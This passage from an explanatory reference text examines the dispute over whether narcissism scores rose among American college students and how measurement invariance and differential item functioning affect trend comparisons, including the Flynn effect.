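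A reviewer raised a puzzle about these results in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* (2026). Many people cooperate only if they expect others to do the same, so a widespread belief in decline should have reduced cooperation. One possible answer is that students can think society is getting worse and still expect fellow students to cooperate. Experimenters could test this by asking players to predict their partner's choice before making their own, and repeating the question in later years.

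Future comparisons now have a much better baseline. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player cooperation experiment, with real rewards, among globally representative samples totaling 101,123 people in 125 countries. About two thirds of them cooperated. Researchers who repeat the experiment in twenty years with the same instructions and equivalent stakes will be able to measure a trend without relying on students or adjusting for hundreds of different experimental designs.

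## Did narcissism rise among American students?

In 2008, Twenge and her coauthors reported that American college students had become more narcissistic since 1982, while Trzesniewski, Donnellan and Robins found no change. Both groups used the same questionnaire, and their averages for the early 1980s were almost identical. They disagreed about the 2000s, particularly about which colleges should represent that decade.

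### The questionnaire

The Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) usually has 40 pairs of statements, and people choose the statement in each pair that describes them better. In one pair, for example, they choose between enjoying being the center of attention and feeling uncomfortable there. Each narcissistic choice earns one point, so scores run from 0 to 40. American students average about 16.

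Raskin and Hall published the first version of the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) in 1979, using psychiatry's description of narcissistic personality disorder as a guide. But as Stickel (2022) explains in *Time Trends in Narcissism*, the NPI measures a trait in the general population, and no score marks the point at which narcissism becomes pathological.

The pairs cover different traits, including leadership, self-reliance, vanity, entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. People who make the narcissistic choice on one pair tend to make it on others. *Meta-analysis of coefficient alpha for scores on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory* (Miller, Nicols and colleagues, 2018) estimates this consistency at .82, where 1 is perfect. Still, one student might score 18 by being a confident leader and another by being vain and manipulative. A rise in the average is much more worrying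 if it comes from answers like the second student's.

### The rise that Twenge and her coauthors reported

*Egos Inflating Over Time* (2008) combined 85 samples of American students, 16,475 people in all, who took the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) between 1982 and 2006. Later samples tended to have higher average scores (β = 0.53, which is the correlation between year and average score because year was the only predictor). The predicted rise over the 24 years was 0.33 standard deviations.

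This amounts to about two points on a 40-point scale. The Jury Expert's *Narcissism in Gen Y* (2009) printed essays by both sides of the debate for trial lawyers who wanted to know whether a juror's generation matters. In their essay, Trzesniewski and Donnellan express the result as percentages, with the average student making the narcissistic choice on 38 percent of the pairs in 1982 and 43 percent in 2006. Those percentages correspond to scores of 15.2 and 17.2.

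Twenge and Campbell preferred to describe the change by how many people it affected. In their essay, they write that 65 percent of students in 2006 scored above the 1982 average, compared with the 50 percent expected if nothing had changed. Twenge and Foster later calculated that the share of students making the narcissistic choice on most pairs rose from 19 percent in 1982 to 30 percent in 2009. A small shift in the average can easily cause such a rise, because many people score just below the halfway mark. But that cutoff is arbitrary, since a student with 21 points isn't noticeably different from one with 19.

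The finding got a lot of attention. In the Los Angeles Times' *Gen Y's ego trip takes a bad turn*, Twenge said she was very worried and that people might start to treat each other badly. In 2009, she and Campbell published the book *The Narcissism Epidemic*.

The 2008 result is less alarming when broken down by sex. The rise was clearer among women, and in the 44 studies that reported the sexes separately, the trend for men was not statistically significant. Trzesniewski and Donnellan suggest that college women may have become more confident and assertive, which would fit Twenge's own earlier finding that women increasingly described themselves with traits once considered masculine. Men may have changed too, since a trend is harder to detect with half the studies.

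Twenge and Campbell say the increase was especially strong after 2000, but 58 of the 85 samples came from 1982 to 2001. The steepest part of the trend therefore depends on only 27 samples.

### The California data

Trzesniewski, Donnellan and Robins used data from three University of California campuses. YouthWorker's *Study* reports that they had more than 26,000 students and that scores had stayed about the same for 25 years. At Berkeley and Santa Cruz, students tested between 1979 and the mid-1980s made the narcissistic choice on 39 percent of the pairs (15.6 points). At Davis in 2006, the figure was about 38 percent (15.2 points).

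They also checked whether young people had become more likely to overrate themselves. Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American high-school seniors, asks them about their grades and how intelligent they think they are. The gap between grades and self-rated intelligence was no larger in 2006 than in 1976. The sample was 410,527, according to the abstract quoted in Bownds (2008), *Are today's young people really more narcissistic?*

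This survey draws a nationally representative sample each year, which is a big advantage over the NPI data. But grades may have become easier to earn, which weakens the comparison. Twenge and Campbell point out that recent seniors were twice as likely to report an A average, although fewer did many hours of homework. If students' opinions of their own intelligence rose along with their grades, the gap between the two would stay the same even though students thought more highly of themselves.

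### The dispute over campuses

Twenge and Foster objected that the California comparison changed campuses partway through. All the students tested before 2002 attended Berkeley or Santa Cruz, and all the later ones attended Davis. They also found that Davis students scored significantly lower on the NPI than students elsewhere. If Davis students had always scored two points lower, a real rise of two points across California would not have shown up in these data.

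The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that a rise took place, because neither side had NPI scores from Davis in the 1980s. Davis students may already have scored two points lower than students elsewhere, or they may have scored the same and not changed while students at other colleges did.

Twenge and Foster also argued that changes in the students' ethnic mix had hidden a rise in narcissism. They reported that scores increased within ethnic groups between 2002 and 2007.

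Their best evidence came from following one campus at a time. At Davis, average scores rose between 2002 and 2007, at least as fast per year as in the national data. The Davis samples included 58,287 students over 14 years, or about 4,200 per year, so chance would typically move a yearly average by only 0.1 points. At the national rate, scores would rise by about 0.4 points in five years, which samples of this size can detect. So scores at Davis very probably rose during those years, but this is little evidence about the two decades before them.

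Narcissism scores from the University of South Alabama cover a longer period, and they rose from the 1990s to the 2000s. But the baseline is weak because it is a single sample of 119 students from 1994. Its average has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, while the national trend predicts a rise of only 1.2 points between 1994 and 2008.

In 2010, the critics Roberts, Edmonds and Grijalva combined the California data with the 85 samples from *Egos Inflating Over Time* and found no change over time. According to Twenge and colleagues, two thirds of the combined data from the 2000s came from Davis, and the rise reappeared when Twenge and Foster controlled for campus. As a rough calculation, if the Davis students averaged 15.2 and the rest averaged 17.2, the overall average would be 15.9. A 2-point rise outside Davis from the 1982 level of 15.2 would then appear as a rise of 0.7 in the combined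 data.

Trzesniewski and Donnellan argued, more basically, that none of the NPI data could describe a generation. Students who volunteer for psychology studies aren't a random sample of any population, and combining many such samples doesn't make them representative. Students at conventional four-year colleges also made up only about a fifth of Americans aged 18 to 24. Trzesniewski and Donnellan applied this criticism to their own California results too, and warned readers to interpret them cautiously.

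Samples of student volunteers can't establish the average narcissism of young Americans. They can still show a trend if their bias stays constant over time, but nobody knows whether it did. The 85 samples in *Egos Inflating Over Time* also came from different campuses in different years. Differences between campuses would mostly cancel out across so many samples, unless the kinds of colleges with published NPI scores gradually changed. In their 2021 paper, Twenge and her coauthors acknowledge that they can't rule out such a change.

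In *The narcissism epidemic is dead* (2017), Wetzel and her coauthors reported a decline of 0.27 standard deviations from the 1990s to the 2010s, after adjusting for NPI items that did not work equally well across cohorts. University of Konstanz's *Is there a narcissism epidemic?* says that the decline had been continuous since the early 1990s and began before the 2008 economic crisis. But all 1,166 students in Wetzel's 1990s sample were at Berkeley, and most of the 33,647 in the 2000s sample were at Davis, so any decline between those decades could again be a difference between the two campuses. The yearly averages at Davis also rose from 2002 to 2008, which doesn't fit a continuous decline.

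### How the two sides measured size

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a change. Trzesniewski and Donnellan examined 31 attitudes and traits in Monitoring the Future and concluded that 22 had not changed meaningfully between 1976 and 2006. They considered a change meaningful only if the correlation with year was at least .10.

The critics calculated their correlations from individuals, while *Egos Inflating Over Time* calculated its 0.53 from averages. As shown earlier, a rise of 0.33 standard deviations gives a correlation a little under .10 among individuals if participants are spread evenly over the years. The entire narcissism trend would therefore have fallen below the critics' threshold. The two sides could disagree about whether the same change was an epidemic or nothing without either making an arithmetic mistake.

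However, some of the survey results really were close to zero. The correlation between self-esteem and year was −.02. It would have been about .11 if high-school students' self-esteem had risen by 0.39 standard deviations, as Gentile and her coauthors found in their cross-temporal meta-analysis. The two studies cover somewhat different years, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about trends based on whatever samples researchers happened to publish.

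It is also hard to say whether two points matter. Twenge and Campbell argue that they do, since the standardized effect of secondhand smoke on lung cancer is less than a quarter the size of this difference. The comparison isn't very helpful, because lung cancer is harmful and choosing two more boastful statements on a questionnaire may not be. Trzesniewski and Donnellan reply that nobody knows how many extra points on the NPI would be a problem, and they doubt that two should affect the choice of a jury.

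Twenge and Campbell also cite a national survey of almost 35,000 adults, conducted for the National Institutes of Health. About 9 percent of people in their twenties had met the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder at some point, compared with 3 percent of people over 60. Older people have had more time to develop the disorder, so Twenge and Campbell take the gap as evidence of a generational increase. But a 70-year-old may not remember how they behaved at 22, or may describe it more kindly. The diagnoses are also doubtful, since the survey put the disorder's prevalence at more than 6 percent, while a systematic review cited by Stickel put it at 0.26 percent.

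### Did the recession end the rise?

By 2021, Twenge and her coauthors had changed their account, proposing that narcissism rose until about 2008 and then fell because of the Great Recession (December 2007 to June 2009). Poor job prospects might make students more modest about their futures and more aware that they need other people.

For the new analysis, Twenge and colleagues collected 164 samples with 35,095 students, excluding Davis and South Alabama, which they analyzed separately. Scores rose by 0.24 standard deviations (about 1.6 points) between 1982 and 2008, then fell by 0.16 (about 1.1 points) between 2009 and 2013. Both changes were statistically significant. Scores also rose and then fell at Davis (2002–2015) and at South Alabama (1994–2016), although the rise at South Alabama narrowly missed significance.

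The agreement between the three data sets is good evidence that scores fell after 2008, but much weaker evidence that the recession caused the fall. In the national data, scores were slightly lower in years with higher unemployment (r = −.17). At Davis and South Alabama, unemployment was not significantly related to scores over the full period. Scores at Davis rose and fell with the share of young people in work, but this relationship disappeared after controlling for year.

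The timing also fits the unemployment explanation poorly. If unemployment lowers narcissism, scores should have risen again as the job market recovered. By 2015 and 2016 the recovery was well underway, but scores at both campuses were still low. The researchers suggest that something else held them down after 2013, possibly social media, where people constantly compare themselves with others who seem to be doing better. If so, social media could also explain some of the earlier decline.

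In 2016, Leckelt and his coauthors repeated Bianchi's analysis of narcissism and unemployment in early adulthood and found the effect only in men. *Egos Inflating Over Time* found a clear rise only in women. So explaining the end of the rise by the recession means assuming that an effect found only in men ended a trend seen mainly in women.

Results from other countries don't point to the recession either. *Recent changes in narcissism of Chinese youth* (Gao, Thomaes and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 samples with 14,795 participants and found that scores fell between 2008 and 2017 (β = −0.49). The trend did not depend on the region, the share of women or which of two versions of the questionnaire researchers used. China's economy grew throughout this period, so a recession can't be the reason. The decline also counts against the theory that individualism makes people narcissistic, because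 that theory predicts a rise in China. In South Korea, however, Lee and coauthors reported an increase among college students between 1999 and 2014.

### A much larger collection

*A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic?* (Oberleiter, Stickel and Pietschnig, 2024; in print 2025) is the largest analysis so far. It combined 1,105 studies from 55 countries, with 1,621 samples and 546,225 people tested between 1982 and 2023. The researchers included students and other adults, and converted scores from shorter questionnaires and from rating scales to the 40-point format.

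Scores fell over time in nearly every analysis. Across all samples and formats, they fell by 0.145 points per year, which would be about 6 points over 41 years. The researchers conclude that there was no narcissism epidemic at any point in the past four decades.

Most of this global decline can't be assumed to reflect a real fall in narcissism, because the mix of samples changed. By the paper's counts, about 80 percent of samples collected up to 2008 came from North America, compared with 45 percent of later ones. The share of student samples fell from 79 to 46 percent. Both changes would lower the average. European students scored 1 to 2 points below North American students, and participants in Asia scored about 2.6 points below North Americans. By this report's calculation, the growing share of European and Asian samples alone would lower the average by about half a point. Oberleiter and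 colleagues acknowledge that the mix of regions may have made the global decline steeper.

*Development of narcissism across the life span* (2024), a meta-analysis of studies that followed the same people over time, found that narcissism typically declines from childhood to old age. Adding older adults to a collection that began mostly with students would therefore also lower the average score.

In an earlier version of the Vienna data, older participants and different questionnaires produced most of the apparent decline in narcissism. Stickel's thesis analyzed that version, which had 1,433 samples up to 2020, and controlled for age, sex, student status and questionnaire format. Among all American samples, the trend was clearly negative without the controls (β = −.275) but trivial and nonsignificant with them. Worldwide, the controls, which did not include region, weakened the trend from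 −.235 to −.092.

### What American students show

The fairest comparison with *Egos Inflating Over Time* uses only American students who took the standard 40-item NPI. The Vienna data contain 371 such samples. Average scores in these samples fell by 0.053 points per year (p = .004), or 2.2 points between 1982 and 2023. The decline is slightly steeper after controlling for age and sex. The decline in the Vienna data is therefore not just a result of including older people and other countries.

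When the researchers let the slope of the decline change partway through the forty years, the best fit was a nearly flat line until 2017, followed by a fall of 0.91 points per year until 2022. That is 4.6 points in five years, more than twice the rise that started the dispute. But the estimate is very imprecise. We calculate from its p-value that the five-year fall could have been anywhere from about 1 to 8 points.

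A change this fast should make us suspicious of the samples. Stickel's version of the data, which ended in 2020, had 362 samples of American students and showed no significant trend. The published version has a net increase of only nine samples, but its trend is significant. A handful of large or unusual recent samples may be responsible, or researchers may have recruited different kinds of students during the pandemic. It is too early to say that American students have become much more modest since 2017.

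The years before 2008 matter more for the original question. The table converts the main estimates for American students into NPI points, assuming a standard deviation of 6.9 for the 2021 analysis.

| Analysis | Years | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| *Egos Inflating Over Time* | 1982–2006 | +2.0 |
| Twenge and colleagues (2021) | 1982–2008 | +1.6 |
| Twenge and colleagues (2021) | 2009–2013 | −1.1 |
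| Oberleiter and colleagues, straight line | 1982–2023 | −2.2 |
| Oberleiter and colleagues, line with one bend | 1982–2017 | +0.7, not significant |
| Oberleiter and colleagues, line with one bend | 2017–2022 | −4.6 |

Oberleiter and colleagues also fitted separate lines to American samples from 1982 to 2008. The slope ranged from −0.012 to 0.042 points per year, depending on whether they included nonstudents and other formats. Over 26 years, that is between a fall of 0.3 points and a rise of 1.1 points. The upper figure is about half the original estimate.

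Stickel's results for the same period are more suggestive of a rise. With controls, scores increased significantly among all American samples before 2008 (β = .248), but the upward trend among students alone was not significant. It therefore seems likely that scores rose somewhat before 2008, perhaps by about a point, although the data are also compatible with no change.

The Vienna researchers are right to reject the word "epidemic". But *Is Narcissism Really on the Rise Among Younger Generations?*, their article for general readers, overstates their findings when it says they found no evidence of any increasing trend, even in the United States or among college students. Their own paper reports a small but significant rise before 2008 among student samples worldwide when all questionnaire formats are included.

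Opposite changes in different parts of the NPI may also offset each other in the total score. In the 72 to 75 samples that reported these parts separately, Oberleiter and colleagues found that superiority fell while entitlement and exploitativeness rose. Entitlement rose by 0.02 points per year, or 0.8 points over the full period. They consider this result uncertain because there were few such samples and they were unevenly spread over the years. Wetzel and her coauthors, however, found that entitlement fell by 0.28 standard deviations among American students. At South Alabama, entitlement and exploitativeness didn't change significantly, and the decline after 2008 came mainly from authority, self-sufficiency, superiority and exhibitionism.

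The results for men and women are no clearer. Oberleiter and colleagues write in their discussion that scores fell among American women and stayed level among men, the reverse of what one would expect from the 2008 paper. But in their results section, they say the same analysis showed smaller changes in samples with more women. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, basing an explanation on either pattern would be unwise.

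### Why the verdict changed

The simplest reason is that the Vienna analysis covers more years. When scores rise and then fall, the slope of a straight line fitted to them depends on where the data end. The 2021 paper illustrates this with samples that Twenge and her coauthors selected by their original rules. The correlation between average score and year was 0.53 in the data through 2006, but only 0.09 in the updated collection, which ran to 2013 and left out Davis and South Alabama.

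The rise before 2008 also shrank, which later data can't explain. The Vienna researchers had 185 samples of American students from that period, while *Egos Inflating Over Time* had 85 samples up to 2006. Perhaps the additional samples had lower scores in the 2000s, or higher ones in the 1980s, and the original 85 overestimated the rise by chance. The two teams also selected samples differently. Twenge and her coauthors accepted only undergraduates at conventional four-year colleges and excluded samples more than 79 percent male or female. The Vienna team accepted students from any American college.

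The campus problem could also be responsible. In the 2021 paper, Davis and South Alabama supplied nearly half of the 68,722 students that Twenge and her coauthors had collected. Oberleiter and colleagues gave larger samples more weight and don't report a control for campus. If their data include the large Davis samples, that college's unusually low scores could pull down the average for the 2000s, as they did when Roberts, Edmonds and Grijalva combined the two sides' data in 2010.

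The Vienna team has published its data and code, so anyone can check this. A new analysis could repeat the regression for American students up to 2008, first without the Davis samples and then with a separate baseline for each campus. If the slope rose to about 0.08 points per year, the original estimate would look roughly right, and mixing campuses would have hidden the increase in the larger collection. If the slope stayed near zero, the most likely explanation would be that the 85 samples in *Egos Inflating Over Time* were not typical of American students even at the time.

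## Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in every cohort

Both sides of the narcissism dispute assumed that a score of 17 meant the same thing in 1982 as in 2006. But one item on the NPI is a pair of statements about whether students like to display their bodies. A student who grew up posting photographs online might say they do without being vainer than a student in 1990 who said they didn't. If enough items changed in this way, average scores could rise or fall while students' narcissism stayed the same.

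Measurement invariance is the property that rules this out. A questionnaire has it if people with the same level of a trait answer in the same way, whatever cohort they belong to. In terms of probabilities,

P(answer | trait, cohort) = P(answer | trait)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know how narcissistic a student is, the student's cohort should tell us nothing more about the answers.

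Cohorts can still differ in the trait itself. Suppose 40 percent of moderately narcissistic students and 70 percent of highly narcissistic students choose a certain statement in both 1990 and 2010. If the highly narcissistic group grows from a quarter of all students to half, the share choosing the statement rises from 47.5 to 55 percent, which reflects a real change in narcissism. But if 50 percent of moderately narcissistic students choose the statement in 2010, up from 40 percent in 1990, the statement has become easier to endorse. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, which means that people with the same level of a trait have different chances of endorsing an item depending on their group.

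To test a statement, researchers check whether people in one cohort choose it more often than people in another cohort with the same level of narcissism. They can't observe that level directly, so they infer it from answers to the other statements.

### Why equal loadings are not enough

Researchers usually test invariance with a model that splits each answer into three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + residual

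The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero, which researchers usually set at the average of one cohort. The loading is how much the expected answer rises with each unit increase in the trait. The residual covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a bad mood. On the NPI, people choose one statement from each pair, so the intercept and loading determine the probability of choosing the narcissistic one. Some models for such questions use a threshold instead of an intercept.

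Invariance comes in levels, and each level permits more comparisons between cohorts.

| Level | What must be equal across cohorts | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of traits and the questions that reflect each one | Whether the questionnaire has the same structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait varies and how it relates to other things |
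| Scalar | Also the intercepts or thresholds | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the variance of the residuals | The spread of raw scores as well as their averages |

A trend over decades compares averages, so it requires scalar invariance. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, note a widespread belief that equal loadings are sufficient. They argue that researchers who don't also test the intercepts may overlook bias.

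Suppose people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. In 1985 the expected rating is 3 + 0.8 × trait, and in 2005 it is 3.5 + 0.8 × trait. The loading is 0.8 in both years, but the average rating rises by half a point even if the trait hasn't changed. Correlations between questions don't show this shift, because adding the same number to everyone's answer leaves them unchanged. A questionnaire can therefore keep the same internal consistency for decades while the same average score comes to indicate a different level of the trait.

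Unequal loadings cause a different problem. If the formula for 2005 were 3 + 1.2 × trait, people with average trait levels would answer as they did in 1985, but people high in the trait would give higher ratings than before and people low in it would give lower ones. No single correction could make the two years' ratings comparable.

### How far a few questions can move the total

Suppose the narcissistic statement in six of the NPI's 40 pairs becomes easier to endorse, so that people at every level of narcissism are 10 percentage points more likely to choose it. The average total score then rises by 6 × 0.10, or 0.6 points. With a standard deviation of 7, this is a standardized change of about 0.09, even though nobody has become more narcissistic.

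That is roughly a quarter of the 0.33 rise that *Egos Inflating Over Time* reported. To produce the whole rise of about two points, 20 of the 40 pairs would have to shift by 10 percentage points in the same direction. Shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, so the total score on a long questionnaire has some protection against changes in individual pairs.

A change in the meaning of a few questions can affect a shorter scale more. If three of the six altered pairs belonged to a nine-question scale with a standard deviation of 2, the average on that scale would rise by 0.3 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. A change in meaning that barely affects the total score can therefore distort a conclusion about one part of narcissism.

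### The NPI in three student cohorts

In *The Narcissism Epidemic Is Dead; Long Live the Narcissism Epidemic*, Wetzel and her coauthors were the first to test whether the NPI works the same way across cohorts. They compared 1,166 students from the 1990s, 33,647 from the 2000s and 25,412 from the 2010s, all aged 18 to 24. The students of 1992 had answered only 32 of the 40 pairs, so the analysis used those 32. The answers suggested three facets, which the researchers named leadership (13 pairs), vanity (12) and entitlement (9). Some pairs counted toward two facets.

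They began with a model in which every pair worked identically in all three cohorts. The software then showed which loading or intercept would most improve the model's fit if it could differ between cohorts. They let that loading or intercept differ, fitted the model again, and repeated this until no remaining difference reached a minimum size. They set this minimum because even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a sample of 60,000. It was 0.25 for an intercept, and was adapted from the rules that Educational Testing Service, the organization behind the GRE, uses to check exam questions.

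The other pairs served as anchor items, questions that work the same way in every cohort and so put all the scores on one scale. If the anchors indicate that 2010s students are 0.2 standard deviations less vain than 1990s students, the model predicts how many 2010s students should choose the vain statement in each remaining pair. It attributes any difference from that prediction to the pair rather than the students.

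When the researchers treated narcissism as a single trait, four of the 32 pairs worked differently in the 1990s than in later years. When they treated it as three separate facets, they found seven. The largest difference was in a choice between being a special person and being no better or worse than most people. Students of the 1990s were more likely to call themselves special than later students with the same levels of leadership and vanity. The intercepts differed by 0.55, which means that if half of later students chose "special", about 71 percent of comparable students from the 1990s would (this reference's calculation from the normal curve that such models use).

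Students in the 1990s were also more willing to say they liked having authority over people, but less willing to choose the vain answer in the pairs about compliments, new fashions and displaying their bodies. Students in the 2010s were less willing to say they liked being the center of attention. The last of the seven pairs, about being a good leader, loaded differently on entitlement in the 1990s.

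The table shows the change, in standard deviations, from the 1990s to the 2010s. In each cell, the estimate before the arrow assumes that every pair worked the same way in each cohort, and the estimate after it allows for the pairs that didn't.

| | All students | Asian students | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall narcissism | −0.25 → −0.27 | −0.09 → −0.10 | −0.39 → −0.36 |
| Leadership | −0.30 → −0.20 | −0.30 → −0.22 | −0.30 → −0.16 |
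| Vanity | −0.09 → −0.16 | 0.18 → 0.21 | −0.29 → −0.08 |
| Entitlement | −0.27 → −0.28 | −0.11 → −0.11 | −0.39 → −0.40 |

Adjusting the overall score changed the decline by only 0.02 standard deviations, or about 0.14 points on the full NPI, because the differences between pairs mostly cancelled out, as they can on a long questionnaire. They didn't cancel out for leadership, where the pairs about authority, being special and being the center of attention all made students of the 1990s look higher relative to those of the 2010s. Adjusting for these pairs removed a third of the apparent decline in leadership. Among all students, the adjustment had the opposite effect on vanity, because three pairs had made the students of the 1990s look less vain than they were.

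### How much to trust the adjustment

The adjusted vanity results are inconsistent with each other. Asian students made up a little over 40 percent of both the 1990s and the 2010s cohorts, so the change among all students should be close to a weighted average of the changes in the two groups. Before adjustment, that average is about −0.10 and the reported change for all students is −0.09. After adjustment, the average is about +0.04, but the reported change is −0.16. In the other rows of the table, the two figures are close both before and after adjustment.

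This is probably because vanity had the fewest reliable anchors. Five of its 12 pairs had intercepts that differed between cohorts in the analysis of all students, and the separate analyses of Asian and other students allowed different sets of pairs to vary between cohorts. We can't tell from these results whether vanity rose or fell.

The overall decline also depends on which pairs the researchers allowed to vary. When they treated each year as its own group, no year up to 2013 differed from 1992 by more than 0.11 standard deviations, and the largest later gap was 0.17. The largest decline those limits allow between the 1990s and the 2010s is about 0.19, compared with the headline figure of 0.27. Wetzel and her coauthors explain in a footnote that the two analyses aren't directly comparable because they allowed different pairs to vary. The choice of pairs evidently mattered more than the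 decision to adjust at all, which changed the overall estimate by 0.02.

It is also unclear why the pairs worked differently. The researchers conclude that students came to interpret some statements in a new way, but the cohorts also came from different campuses. The whole 1990s cohort came from Berkeley, which is highly selective, and its students may be inclined in any decade to call themselves special compared with most people. The researchers suggest that the small size of the 1990s cohort may partly explain why most of the differences involved it. Chance seems unlikely to explain this, because with 1,166 students it would typically move an intercept by only about 0.04. Giving the same 32 pairs to Berkeley students today would help. If they still chose "special" unusually often for their level of narcissism, the campus would be the better explanation.

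Changes within the later cohorts are easier to interpret, because most pairs worked the same way in the 2000s and the 2010s. A change in the meaning of the questions therefore probably doesn't explain why scores fell at Davis after 2008. But the data begin in 1992, ten years after *Egos Inflating Over Time* starts, so we can't tell whether students in 1982 understood the questions as later students did.

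One of the paper's results may come from mislabeled students. In the version in the University of California's repository, 26 percent of the 2010 sample is African American, compared with 2 percent in every other year from 2002 to 2015. The Asian share drops from 42 to 24 percent in 2010, then returns to 43 percent the next year. Student bodies don't change that fast, so this looks like a coding error. It would affect about half of the 2,260 African American students in the analysis. Asian students score lower on the NPI on average than African American students. If some were counted as African American in 2010, that could explain much of the unusually steep decline reported for African Americans between the 2000s and the 2010s (d = −0.55). It might also explain why several questions appeared to work differently over time for African Americans but not for white or Asian students.

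### Rising intelligence test scores

Intelligence tests raise the same problem on a larger scale. During the twentieth century, average scores rose by about three IQ points per decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. If the tests are invariant, people became better at the abilities the tests are meant to measure. If they aren't, some of the gain may reflect something else, such as familiarity with a certain kind of puzzle.

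In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five sets of scores. Three were original Dutch data from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (1967 to 1999), the Differential Aptitude Test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test called the RAKIT (1982 to 1993). The other two were reanalyses of other researchers' published data. Their models treated each subtest, such as a vocabulary test, as one of several measures of a broader ability.

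A rise in the shared ability should raise each subtest in proportion to its loading, which allows a fairly strict check. Suppose three verbal subtests have equal loadings, and over thirty years two of them rise by 0.2 standard deviations while the third rises by 0.6. Better verbal ability could account for 0.2 of the third subtest's gain, but the other 0.4 must come from something specific to that subtest.

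Wicherts and colleagues conclude from the real data that invariance between cohorts is "untenable", and they found shifted intercepts in some subtests but not in others. A rise in total IQ over these periods therefore doesn't measure how much the underlying abilities improved. People may still have become smarter, since gains in the shared abilities could account for part of the rise. And where later test takers solved more puzzles than earlier ones, that improvement was real even if it didn't extend to the rest of the test.

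Some trends in test scores don't have this problem. In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found a decline in reasoning with figures among German secondary school students, using scores that met the requirement of invariance. This decline is easier to interpret than a change in total scores that were never tested for invariance.

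### When people judge themselves against their peers

Even when the words of a question keep their meaning, the standard people use to answer it can change. Someone deciding whether they are assertive probably compares themselves with the people around them. If everyone becomes more assertive, a typical person will still seem average by comparison, and the scores may not change.

Suppose a person's answer depends on their own level of a trait minus half the average level of their peers. If everyone's level rises by 0.4 standard deviations, answers rise by only 0.2, so the questionnaire shows half the real increase. If people judged themselves entirely by comparison with their peers, it would show no increase.

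Such a questionnaire could still work well within a single year. The most assertive student on a corridor would get the highest score, and the scores might predict who speaks up in class. Psychologists usually validate questionnaires with this kind of evidence, but it does little to show whether the averages from 1985 and 2005 are comparable.

A new comparison group can also change scores when the trait itself has not changed. Students who used to compare themselves with classmates may now compare themselves with successful strangers online and rate themselves lower as a result. Twenge and colleagues treated the low narcissism scores after 2013 as a real drop, but a higher standard of comparison could have produced them even if students behaved as arrogantly as before.

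In the NPI pair about being special, students choose between being "special" and being "no better or no worse" than "most people", so they are explicitly comparing themselves with others. Later students chose "special" less often than equally narcissistic students of the 1990s, as we would expect if they had come to think more highly of everyone else. But "no better or no worse" may simply have become a more attractive answer. The result could also reflect a difference between campuses.

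To measure how much self-ratings depend on the comparison group, researchers could randomly assign students to rate themselves against classmates, people they follow online, or short descriptions of fictional people that stay the same from year to year. If the three groups gave similar answers, shifting standards would be a minor concern. If the answers differed widely, questions about countable behavior, such as how often someone interrupted a friend last week, would be a safer basis for measuring a trend.

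### What item-level tests cannot detect

Every adjustment for changed questions depends on trusting the anchors, the questions assumed to work the same way in every cohort. Suppose people endorse seven of ten questions as often as they did years ago and the other three more often. The trait may have stayed the same while those three questions became easier to endorse, or it may have risen while the other seven became just hard enough to endorse to offset the rise. Both explanations predict the same answers. The usual procedure is to choose the explanation in which fewer questions changed, which is sensible if most questions are stable and misleading if most are not. Comparing successive AI models on a changing test also requires trustworthy anchors.

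If all the questions shift together, no anchors remain. In the model, the probability of endorsing a question depends on

intercept + loading × trait

If we add 0.33 to everyone's trait level in the later cohort and subtract 0.33 × loading from each question's intercept, the sum for every person on every question stays the same. A rise in the trait and a general shift in the intercepts are therefore interchangeable, much as age, period and cohort slopes were in the algebra of trends. For example, students might gradually stop feeling that they should sound modest on a questionnaire, making all 40 NPI pairs about 6 percentage points easier to endorse. The average total would rise by 2.4 points, slightly more than the rise reported in 2008, and the NPI would pass a test of invariance.

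Only evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as ratings by roommates or experiments in which students divide money with a stranger, could reveal this kind of shift. The experiments would be the stronger check, because roommates may also change their standards.

A cross-temporal meta-analysis can't test invariance using published averages alone. When Twenge and colleagues reanalyzed the Davis scores, they had only yearly averages, standard deviations and sample sizes, so they couldn't repeat the item-level analysis. Most papers from the 1980s that a meta-analyst might collect also report only summary statistics like these.

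Even separate averages for each part of a questionnaire can't show which questions people answered differently over time. Future meta-analysts could see this if every study reported the share of people choosing each answer, which for the NPI means only 40 numbers. With those numbers and the loadings from one large data set, they could also check whether answers to the different questions had shifted together.

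### When the changed answer is part of the change

An adjustment can also remove a meaningful change. If students are now more willing to say they like displaying their bodies than equally vain students were in the past, the adjustment removes that difference as a property of the question. But new norms about bodies and modesty are a cultural change, which is what many researchers use cross-temporal meta-analysis to find. Treating the difference as an error assumes that only changes shared by many questions count.

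*Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014) takes this objection further for intelligence tests. Researchers use statistical models to identify abilities from differences among people of the same period. If an ability hardly varies within a period, this method can't detect it, even if the ability has changed enormously between periods. Suppose nearly every child in one decade does arithmetic by counting on fingers, and nearly every child in a later decade uses written methods. The choice of method would explain little about who does best within either group, but much of the difference between the groups. A test of invariance could show this effect only as a change in the questions.

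Fox and Mitchum therefore predicted how invariance should fail. They theorized that later cohorts are better at seeing abstract similarities between things that look different. They analyzed two 30-question tests, one using sequences of letters and the other using months and days. In the sequence *aybycydy*, the repeated *y* makes the pattern easy to see, and the next letter is *e*. The sequence *abbacddceff* also continues with *e*, but to see why, one has to notice that *a*, *c* and *e* play the same role in three different groups of four. They classified every question by features like these.

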